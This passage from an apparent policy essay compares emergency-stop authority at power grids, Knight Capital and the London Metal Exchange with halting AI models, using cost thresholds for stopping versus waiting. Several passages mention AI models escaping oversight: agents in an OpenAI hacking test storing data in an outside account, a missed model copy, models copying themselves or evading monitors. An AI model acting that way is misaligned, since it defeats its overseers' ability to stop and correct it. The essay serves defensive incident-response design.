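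The operators had no simulator training and had never dealt with a major disturbance. Their NERC certification covered basic operations but little about emergencies. Their manager had heard by 3:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company never formally declared an emergency.

Enbridge's staff dismissed alarms because they had a familiar explanation for them. At FirstEnergy, the alarms had failed, and staff took their silence as a reason to dismiss warnings from other people. An AI developer should therefore treat a failed monitor as an incident. If customers report that a model is misbehaving and the dashboard shows nothing unusual, the responder should check that the dashboard is still updating before reassuring anyone.

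The authority of MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw the grid across much of the Midwest, was less clear. The Task Force listed MISO in one passage of its report among the organisations with authority to order emergency action, but found in another that it lacked clear authority and the ability to act. NERC afterwards told MISO to check its agreements with member utilities, including whether it could direct them to shed load. If MISO's managers didn't know beforehand whether it could, its operators were unlikely to work it out during the emergency.

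### Protection from lawsuits and retaliation

The Task Force's eighth recommendation was to protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines. It called on legislators and regulators to make both companies and individuals immune from lawsuits, and to affirm publicly that such load shedding is not a sign of operator failure. The Task Force warned that without this protection, operators might hesitate for fear of lawsuits or retaliation.

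The Task Force did not find that fear had stopped FirstEnergy's operators. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't have helped them recognise the emergency, and their company would still have needed a quick way to disconnect customers. The recommended protection would matter more in the next emergency, when better-informed operators would know that their decision would cut power to thousands of people.

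Requiring operators to follow approved guidelines keeps the immunity from covering reckless decisions. But an operator facing a new kind of emergency may have no protection unless someone has written good guidelines beforehand. Many grid companies now limit what customers can claim after an interruption, but those limits don't stop an employer from punishing an operator. Public support from the regulator might help, particularly if staff fear the kind of reprisals that offshore workers described.

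Grid operators use this authority in severe emergencies. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled many generating units and led to what NERC (2023) calls the largest controlled load shed in US history. Operators in Texas began ordering cuts early on a Monday morning. The cuts protected the grid from a wider collapse, but many homes lost heating for days and people died. Immunity makes it easier for operators to order such cuts, but it doesn't reduce the harm to customers.

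### From authority to a duty to act

The Task Force also wanted reliability standards to become mandatory, and in 2005 Congress passed a law to allow this. An early standard, TOP-001-1, was meant to give organisations that run the grid "clear decision-making authority" in emergencies. According to FERC, the federal energy regulator, it also required them to act immediately to restore the system's power balance.

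NERC later retired an updated version of that standard, along with another called "Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority". Under NERC's more recent *Transmission Operations* standard, each transmission operator "shall act" to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Permission to act has therefore become a duty, as it does under a pause-by-default rule.

"Transmission operator" here means an organisation that runs part of the grid. That organisation has the duty and must make sure that the person at the desk can carry it out. A regulator that lets AI developers choose who may stop a model should likewise check that they have chosen someone, and that this person is awake and has working controls.

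### What AI developers lack

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear operator's licence, so outsiders have no independent evidence that their on-call engineers have ever practised a shutdown. A company could set its own exam, with simulated incidents and an examiner from another team, but FirstEnergy's experience suggests that testing only routine work would add little. The exam would have to include an incident in which the monitoring is wrong and colleagues give plausible reasons to think the problem is harmless.

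Grid operators can also use physical measurements to work out how large a cut to make. The 1,500 megawatts was calculated as the cut needed to raise the voltage at a key substation from 90.8% of its normal level to 95.9%, just above the 95% that investigators considered the minimum. Nobody can calculate how many users an AI developer must disconnect to bring a deceptive model back within safe limits. Developers can count events such as attempts to leave a restricted environment, and can require a halt after a set number, but a low count may just mean that the model has found a method the monitors don't detect.

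The decision is also harder to automate without reliable measurements. Reactors have long had automatic shutdown systems, but in August 2026 OpenAI was still building a way to end tests automatically.

Nuclear operators also know that they need to stop the chain reaction and keep the fuel cooled, and they have instruments to check both. An AI developer's job is easier in one respect, because a model that has stopped answering requests doesn't need cooling. But the developer may have missed another copy, as OpenAI did in July 2026, or the model may have left software running on somebody else's computers. Before the next incident, developers should write down what "stopped" means for each model, including which copies, credentials and outside connections the responder has to check.

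## Stock trading: Knight Capital and the rules on kill switches

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician missed one of eight servers during a software update. The firm's software made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes while staff tried to find the fault. This case resembles an AI developer's problem more closely than a reactor or a power grid does, because the danger came from software running on the company's own machines.

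The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The server that the technician missed

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

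The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

Knight also reused an order flag that had once activated Power Peg, intending it to activate the new code instead. This was safe only if every server had the update. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician left out the eighth server, and the firm didn't require anyone to check the work.

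At about 8:01 a.m. on the day of the launch, an internal system at Knight started emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost the firm any money.

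### The 45 minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back.

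When the market opened, senior staff noticed that a large position was building in one of the firm's accounts. They couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't issue alerts or display the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The limit was $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the whole $6.65 billion had passed through that account at a steady rate, it would have reached the limit in

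2,700 seconds × $2 million ÷ $6,650 million ≈ 0.8 seconds.

Trading wouldn't have been that steady, but an automatic cut-off could clearly have acted long before anyone understood the problem.

Instead, the technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, an understandable guess because the trouble had started on the new code's first day. This left those servers running the dangerous old code, so customers' orders activated Power Peg on them too.

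This effectively rolled the system back to a version with a worse fault. Disconnecting the router would have been safer because it would have worked whichever version was causing the problem.

### Who could disconnect the router

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router if it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. It concluded that the technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

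The SEC didn't say who was allowed to disconnect the router, whether anyone asked for permission, or who eventually stopped the orders. The Knight case is therefore weak evidence that waiting for an executive delays a shutdown, especially since it happened on a Wednesday morning with senior people already watching. The better explanation is that nobody had decided beforehand that large, unexplained trading was enough reason to disconnect the router, so staff tried to diagnose the problem instead.

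One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit, but the firm hadn't done the same for the router. Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and OpenAI's repair in July 2026 was similarly narrow.

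### The US market access rule

The market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes or duplicates. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

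The rule requires the chief executive to certify each year, before any emergency, that the firm's controls comply. The controls then block bad orders without anyone's approval.

The annual certification didn't help much at Knight. In March 2012, its chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He hadn't noticed that this was weaker than certifying that its controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, all believing that Knight was compliant. The reviews behind those statements had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

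As the SEC describes it, the rule doesn't give a particular employee the right to disconnect a system, but the SEC treated the lack of guidance on disconnecting as a violation of the general duty to have adequate controls and procedures. A regulator of AI developers could likewise penalise a company that has a working switch but hasn't told staff when to use it.

### The European kill function

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Other articles cover the steps before and after a stop. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

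| Step | What the firm must have |
|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Reaching the right people | Contact procedures for outside trading hours, which the firm tests periodically |
| Stopping automatically | A limit on repeated executions that disables the trading system |
| Stopping by hand | The kill function, and a written policy on its use |
| Restarting after the automatic limit | A designated staff member who re-enables the system |
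| Testing | Yearly stress tests, including at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

The kill function cancels waiting orders, but it can't undo completed trades or, by itself, stop a faulty program from sending new orders. Cancelling Knight's waiting orders would have achieved little while the router was still generating more. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market.

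Under Article 2, compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must always have either direct access to the kill function or contact with someone who has it. If the firm chooses contact, a compliance officer who wants to stop trading has to persuade whoever controls the switch. Article 3 gives compliance and risk staff enough authority to "challenge" the people running the algorithms, but not to stop trading themselves.

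The regulation also lets the firm decide, in its usage policy, whether the person operating the switch needs approval. But it goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a means of stopping a model but would not require the company to give any particular role access to it. Under the European rule, someone outside the trading desk can at least reach the switch or the person who controls it. The firm must also have a second monitor, besides the trader, who doesn't report to the trader.

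### How well the controls work

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority checked how ten trading firms were following these rules. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate controls for blocking bad orders. But some hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some hadn't listed who was approved to operate each algorithm. At some firms, compliance staff didn't understand well how the controls worked.

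The review doesn't cover kill functions, so it doesn't show how quickly firms can use them, but the weaknesses it found would matter in an emergency. A compliance officer with direct access to a switch may be reluctant to use it on an algorithm they don't understand, particularly if the trader insists nothing is wrong.

The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, formal assurances that they would make progress. It said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a public information request, that it had made no further data requests since finishing the review. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing in February 2026 because national regulators differed in how they supervised algorithmic trading, including how they supervised firms' controls and testing. The briefing isn't binding, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing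 on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

In an earlier enforcement case, the person closest to the problem stopped it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Payment Expert (2024) reports that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what had reached it, before the trader cancelled the order.

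The trader had also caused the problem and overridden a pop-up warning. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and criticised its real-time monitoring for being too slow to escalate alerts. In this case, the trader's ability to cancel was a useful backup to the slow monitoring.

### The London Metal Exchange at night

Two months earlier, night staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME) could switch off a safeguard but not stop the market. Suspending an exchange's market differs from using a trading firm's kill function because it stops other firms from trading. But the LME's managers were asleep or off duty during the emergency, as an AI developer's might be.

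The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million over the events of 8 March 2022 (*Final Notice*, 2025). The price of nickel had risen by more than 65% the previous day and was still climbing. The exchange used price bands, automatic limits that rejected orders too far from a reference price. Between 1 a.m. and 7:30 a.m. London time, a team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the market.

As the bands rejected more orders, traders asked the Hong Kong team to let the orders through. The team had learned in training that their main job was to let genuine trades go ahead. At about 4:49 a.m. they switched the bands off altogether. The price was then $60,000 a tonne, and by 6:08 it had passed $101,000.

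Only senior managers in London could suspend trading. They could take an emergency call at any hour, but the Hong Kong team didn't call. A written procedure told staff to escalate anything that might warrant a halt, but nobody had trained them to recognize that an extreme price rise might warrant one. Managers had given little other guidance on when to phone because they didn't want to be "prescriptive". That evening, the managers had worried about further price rises but hadn't told Hong Kong. The team sent routine emails about the rising price to mailboxes that nobody monitored overnight.

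A board member woke at about 5:30 a.m. and saw the price on a phone app. Senior managers were discussing it by 6:07, but trading continued until 8:15. They had to decide whether a real market had become disorderly, which is harder than recognising a software fault. They also didn't learn until about a day later that the price bands were off. The night staff's silence therefore explains only the first part of the delay, since managers were involved for the last two hours.

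The LME had given junior staff the power to turn off a safeguard, which let the risk grow. The power to pause trading would have been less dangerous, because a pause might have given somebody time to look at the risk. The European rules for trading firms handle this better. Before a firm sends an order that its controls have blocked, its risk staff must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. An AI developer could likewise let one responder halt a model but require a second person to agree before anyone mutes a monitor or loosens a filter, especially when customers are asking for the change.

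### How far the comparison with AI goes

Stopping Knight's router would have been much like stopping a hosted AI model, because the company controlled the servers and could have cut off the faulty orders centrally without asking its customers to do anything. The fault also came from a routine update. Losses averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a short call for approval would have been expensive.

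The comparison is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. Knight bore most of the losses itself, so it had a strong reason to stop once it understood what was happening. An AI developer may still be earning money from a model that is harming its users or strangers. It therefore has less financial reason to stop quickly, and a rule requiring a quick stop would be more useful there than at Knight.

Knight's trading affected other investors, giving some of them worse prices than they would have got otherwise and others better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%. But Knight, like a grid operator, could measure the problem and set a limit on it. A developer would find this much harder with a deceptive model.

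Trading mistakes are also sometimes reversible. The LME cancelled every nickel trade made from midnight on 8 March. An AI developer often can't undo the harm a model has done, so waiting to be sure before halting a model is riskier than waiting to halt trading.

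## Weighing a needless stop against a late one

A late halt can be very costly, but most alerts are false alarms, and a developer that halts its model for every one of them will keep cutting off its customers for nothing. An on-call responder can weigh these two risks without knowing whether an alert is real, by estimating three quantities:

- p, the chance that the alert is real
- H, the harm the model would do while the responder seeks approval to stop it
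- C, the cost of a needless stop

### The break-even point

If the alert is real, the company stops the model either way, but waiting for approval adds H. If it's false, stopping at once costs C, while waiting costs very little because the executive will leave the model running. The average cost is therefore pH for waiting and (1 − p)C for stopping at once. Stopping at once is better when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

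To take invented figures, suppose a needless stop costs $2 million and the harm during the wait would be $50 million. The threshold is then

2/(2 + 50) ≈ 3.8%.

A responder who sees a 5% chance that the alert is real should stop the model, even though 19 out of 20 such stops will turn out to be needless. A company that punishes people for needless stops would mostly punish good decisions.

The same figures can also justify waiting if only 2 alerts in 100 are real, which is below the threshold. Stopping on all 100 would cost 98 × $2 million = $196 million in needless stops, while waiting each time would cost 2 × $50 million = $100 million in harm. A full shutdown at every alert would therefore cost about twice as much as waiting, though waiting is also a bad policy here.

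A partial restriction, such as disconnecting one tool, can be better than either a full stop or waiting. If a needless restriction costs $0.5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5/50.5, or about 1%, and restricting the model at every alert costs 98 × $0.5 million = $49 million. This assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. With these figures, it has to prevent at least 49% of the harm to be better than waiting, and a responder who has no idea what is going wrong can't assume that it will.

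### What the formula leaves out

H depends on how long approval takes. Suppose the $50 million comes from a model causing $0.5 million of harm a minute for 100 minutes. If a deputy can answer within 10 minutes, H drops to $5 million and the threshold rises to 2/7, or about 29%. A company could therefore reasonably ask responders to call first on a weekday afternoon and let them act alone at 3 a.m.

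Harm doesn't always grow steadily. If a model is copying itself to other machines, more damage may occur in the last few minutes of a delay than in all the earlier ones. If the harm is also irreversible, such as the theft of model weights, H is hard to estimate. Someone who puts it at $50 billion should stop the model when the chance of harm is about 1 in 25,000, which could mean stopping it for almost anything. The company should agree on rough values for each type of incident in advance, because a tired responder will probably guess badly.

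C is also hard to measure because it includes harm to people who depend on the service. A hospital that loses a tool during an emergency may suffer far more than the developer's lost sales suggest. The developer may also bear little of H if the model is harming strangers. A company that counts only its own losses could therefore stop a model needlessly or stop it too late.

Responders also weigh the consequences for themselves. Someone who expects blame for a needless stop, but none for a late one that an executive was slow to approve, has a personal H of zero. Their threshold is C/(C + 0), or 100%, so they will wait until they are certain. This may partly explain why offshore workers were reluctant to stop work even when they had the right to.

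The best argument for escalation is that it can add information. An executive or a colleague may know that the company is running a security test that night, or that a faulty sensor caused the last three alerts of this kind. In the example above, suppose a 10-minute check clears 80 of the 98 false alarms and none of the real ones. That leaves 20 alerts, of which 2 are real, so each has a 10% chance of being real and stopping is clearly right. The needless stops cost 18 × $2 million = $36 million, and the two real incidents do $10 million of harm during the checks. The total is $46 million, less than half the cost of waiting for approval every time.

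OpenAI's 30-minute rule uses a check of this kind, but the saving depends on the check correctly identifying the real alerts. If it wrongly clears one of the two real alerts, that mistake alone will cost at least $50 million, and probably more because nobody will still be seeking approval to stop the model.

Quick checks do miss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a very large company's computer network and had language models sort its security alerts. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks the system had detected, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. Human checkers on a real network may do better, but it would be rash to assume that they miss nothing. Approval can also miss a real danger, as it did before Enbridge's second restart.

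### How many alarms are false

Alarm fatigue sets in when people get so many false alarms that they no longer take them seriously. Anyone who wants responders to halt the model first has to address this, because a low threshold for halting works only if the alerts are worth answering.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. Its nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% were related to a successful attack. At that rate, stopping on every alert would make sense only if a late stop did about 10,000 times as much harm as a needless one.

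At least 49% of the other alerts from 2020 to 2022 were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detected activity that had an innocent explanation, such as a planned security test. At least another 27% were attacks that failed. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from one research centre, whose network was unusually open to outsiders. Their figures also describe raw alerts, most of which should never wake anyone. Figures from Microsoft's customers differ because its software first groups related alerts into incidents. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, report that customers' analysts graded 19% of incidents as real attacks, 35% as false alarms and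 46% as benign. If 19% of pages to an AI developer's responders were real, the rate would be well above the 3.8% threshold in the example. So the case against stopping first depends heavily on how well the company filters alerts before it pages anyone.

There is less evidence that false alarms make people miss real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test in which 51 participants, mostly students, sorted alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. In the 86% group, a typical participant was right about only 33% of the alarms they passed on for investigation, compared with 80% in the other group, and took 40% longer to finish the task. But the share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups.

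Much of the fall from 80% to 33% follows arithmetically from the second group having only seven real alarms among 50. Participants in both groups sorted about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. One person in the second group said they had escalated doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", which at an AI company might mean more needless stops rather than more late ones. Each session lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who has been woken by false alarms every night for six months.

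Companies can also reduce the number of bad alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect attacks, found that rules created much more work if they could raise the same alert repeatedly or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One team reduced its workload while still covering the same threats by following better design principles.

In Canale's simulation, rules that looked at one event at a time caught 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A system that combined weak signals about connected people and machines caught 71% with 19 false alarms a day. An AI developer could likewise wait for two suspicious signs from the same model before paging anyone, unless one sign is serious enough to justify a page by itself.

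Cutting too many alerts risks missing real attacks. Yang and colleagues examined 11 successful attacks and found that network monitoring had raised no alert for four of them. Users or other tools found those four. A developer therefore also needs a way for customers and staff to reach the on-call responder directly.

### Misusing the power to stop

Executive sign-off protects against deliberate misuse as well as honest mistakes. Without it, an engineer with a grudge, or one paid by a competitor, could take down the company's main product. The insider attacks that Canale simulated include an employee using emergency access when there is no emergency, and a request that needs several approvals getting them within seconds. These scenarios are invented, but an emergency shutdown command could be abused in the same ways.

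Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown is a reasonable safeguard, as long as both are on call. It protects against an angry or confused employee acting alone, and the second person is much easier to reach than an executive. But the rule needs a time limit, or a colleague who sleeps through a page can block the halt. The company might let one responder act alone after five minutes without an answer. One person should always be able to order a partial restriction, but nobody should be able to delete a model alone, however urgent it seems.

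A second approval can also be worthless. If a colleague agrees within ten seconds, they may have trusted the first responder without looking at the alert. The company wants fast answers in an emergency, so it can't treat a quick approval as proof of wrongdoing. Someone should check afterwards what each person had seen when they agreed. The review would also deter malicious employees, since their names would be on a log and somebody else could end the outage they caused.

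Attackers outside the company could cause a halt without access to the shutdown command if they learned which behaviour triggers it and provoked that behaviour. They might want to hurt a competitor, demand money, or take a security tool away from a network's defenders. If a developer halted its model whenever somebody tried to misuse it, almost anyone on the internet could turn the model off. Even failed attempts would trigger a halt, and failed attacks made up more than a quarter of the alerts in the supercomputing centre's data.

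The developer can make this harder by requiring evidence that an attack has succeeded, and by blocking the attacker's account before interrupting other users' service. The supercomputing centre used software that could automatically block the internet addresses behind some alerts, a partial restriction with little effect on legitimate users.

An attacker could convincingly fake an emergency several times, wait until responders stop believing the alarm, and then carry out the real attack. After the second or third needless halt, staff will want to turn the alarm off. It would be safer to leave it on and respond more narrowly, such as by disabling only the function the attacker keeps targeting.

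### Evidence and watching an attacker

Stopping a model too abruptly may destroy the information needed to find out what went wrong. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, lists what investigators need:

- the prompt that led to the behaviour
- the version of the model and its settings
- any documents the model had retrieved
- a record of the tools it used
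- the contents of its memory

Waiting for approval can also destroy evidence, because the next request may overwrite some of it. This is another reason to block requests first and delete nothing until staff have made copies.

In July 2026, OpenAI staff preserved evidence while shutting down the hacking test. They saved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. This helped establish that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

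A human attacker presents a harder choice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it's sometimes better not to let attackers know the company has noticed them, so that staff can find out who they are, what they want and how to keep them out. A sudden halt would alert the attacker, but waiting lets the attack continue, so the company should treat waiting as an explicit decision, with a named person responsible and a time limit. Staff might also be able to reduce the risk quietly, for instance by slowing the attacker's account.

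Nobody should keep a dangerous model running while an investigation is under way. At the supercomputing centre, the team detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but investigating them took 53 days on average.

### Letting software do the stopping

Software could remove the wait for approval, but it makes mistakes too. Freitas and Gharib think a fully automatic system needs to be extremely confident, perhaps 99%, to avoid disabling something critical by accident. They say this often makes full automation impractical. Their tool recommends actions and leaves the decision to an analyst.

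Under the formula, a 99% threshold is correct only if a needless stop does 99 times as much harm as waiting. That could be true of disconnecting a hospital's main server because of one suspicious login. A 99% threshold would be far too high for the invented figures above, which gave a threshold of 3.8%. A company that requires near-certainty before its software may act is accepting more late stops, whether or not it has worked out how much harm they do.

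The tool's recommendations for containing an attack were 99% precise and covered 62% of the alerts. However, Freitas and Gharib measured precision against what customers' analysts had done, so a mistaken recommendation counted as correct if the analysts had made the same mistake. Most of the actions were containing a user account or isolating a device. Fewer than 1% were stopping a virtual machine (a software-based computer), which is the closest of the three to halting a hosted model.

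The tool did worse at recognising real attacks. In tests on data from one region, it labelled 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) as false alarms or benign. That percentage is the more important figure for anyone thinking of letting software dismiss alerts, though Freitas and Gharib call the error rare because it affected 2.4% of all incidents.

Canale compared automatic containment with human review in simulation. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 of 73 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks. It averaged 16 actions a day, of which 2 were wrongful, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with a real emergency. Requiring more confidence before acting reduced this to 14 actions a day, of which about 1.3 were wrongful.

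By the formula, two mistakes in 16 would be acceptable as long as a needless containment does less than seven times as much harm as the delay. The bigger problem was the attacks that the system missed. The language model could close alerts as well as act on them, and part of the tradeoff for its speed was that it closed some alerts about real attacks. It might be safer to let software stop things but allow only people to dismiss alerts. Canale doesn't report a test of this arrangement, and it would lose much of the time that automation saved because people would still have to read the alerts that the software didn't act on.

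Canale concludes that automatic containment suits only actions where the software's confidence is high and a mistake would affect few people. Blocking one account or ending one session would qualify, but shutting down a public model would not.

Automatic protections can also disrupt a service unexpectedly. After one outage, OpenAI reported that a circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computing power to its models, which contributed to about 30 minutes of failed and slow requests across several models. Although this circuit breaker wasn't a safety halt, developers should test their automatic halts for similar side effects.

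### Why restarting should take more authority

Once a model is off, there is usually time to ask someone more senior before restarting it, though the company and its customers pay for every hour of delay. A similar calculation shows how long the company should wait. Let q be the chance that the fault is still there, R the harm from restarting with the fault, and D the cost of staying offline for a review. If the review would find the fault, it's worth waiting when

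qR > D.

Suppose there's a 10% chance that the fault remains, and that restarting with it would cause $50 million of harm. A review is worth up to $5 million of lost service. If each hour offline costs $1 million, the company should be willing to wait up to five hours. If the cause is unknown and the possible harm is catastrophic, even a long ban on redeployment could be worthwhile.

Whoever approves the restart also needs evidence that the repair works. OpenAI's approach after 20 July was stricter than its restart earlier that month. It set separate conditions for each type of work, including limits on network access, monitoring and review, and didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests to resume. This takes more effort than restarting the whole system, but it lets the company resume safe work without making one decision about everything.

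Slow restarts also make people less willing to stop, because they increase C. Suppose again that each hour offline costs $1 million. If a needless stop lasts two hours, C is $2 million and the threshold is 3.8%. If the only people who can approve a restart don't meet for 12 hours, C rises to $12 million and the threshold to 12/62, or about 19%. A sensible responder would then hesitate over an alert with a 10% chance of being real, even though the rule about stopping hasn't changed. Colonial's pipeline was off for more than five days, which made the supervisor's quick decision much more expensive.

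The person who approves restarts also needs to be on call, with a deadline for starting the review. If the alert was plainly false, for example because a sensor broke, a second responder could restart the model within minutes and tell the executive in the morning. The company can reserve the longer review for unexplained stops.
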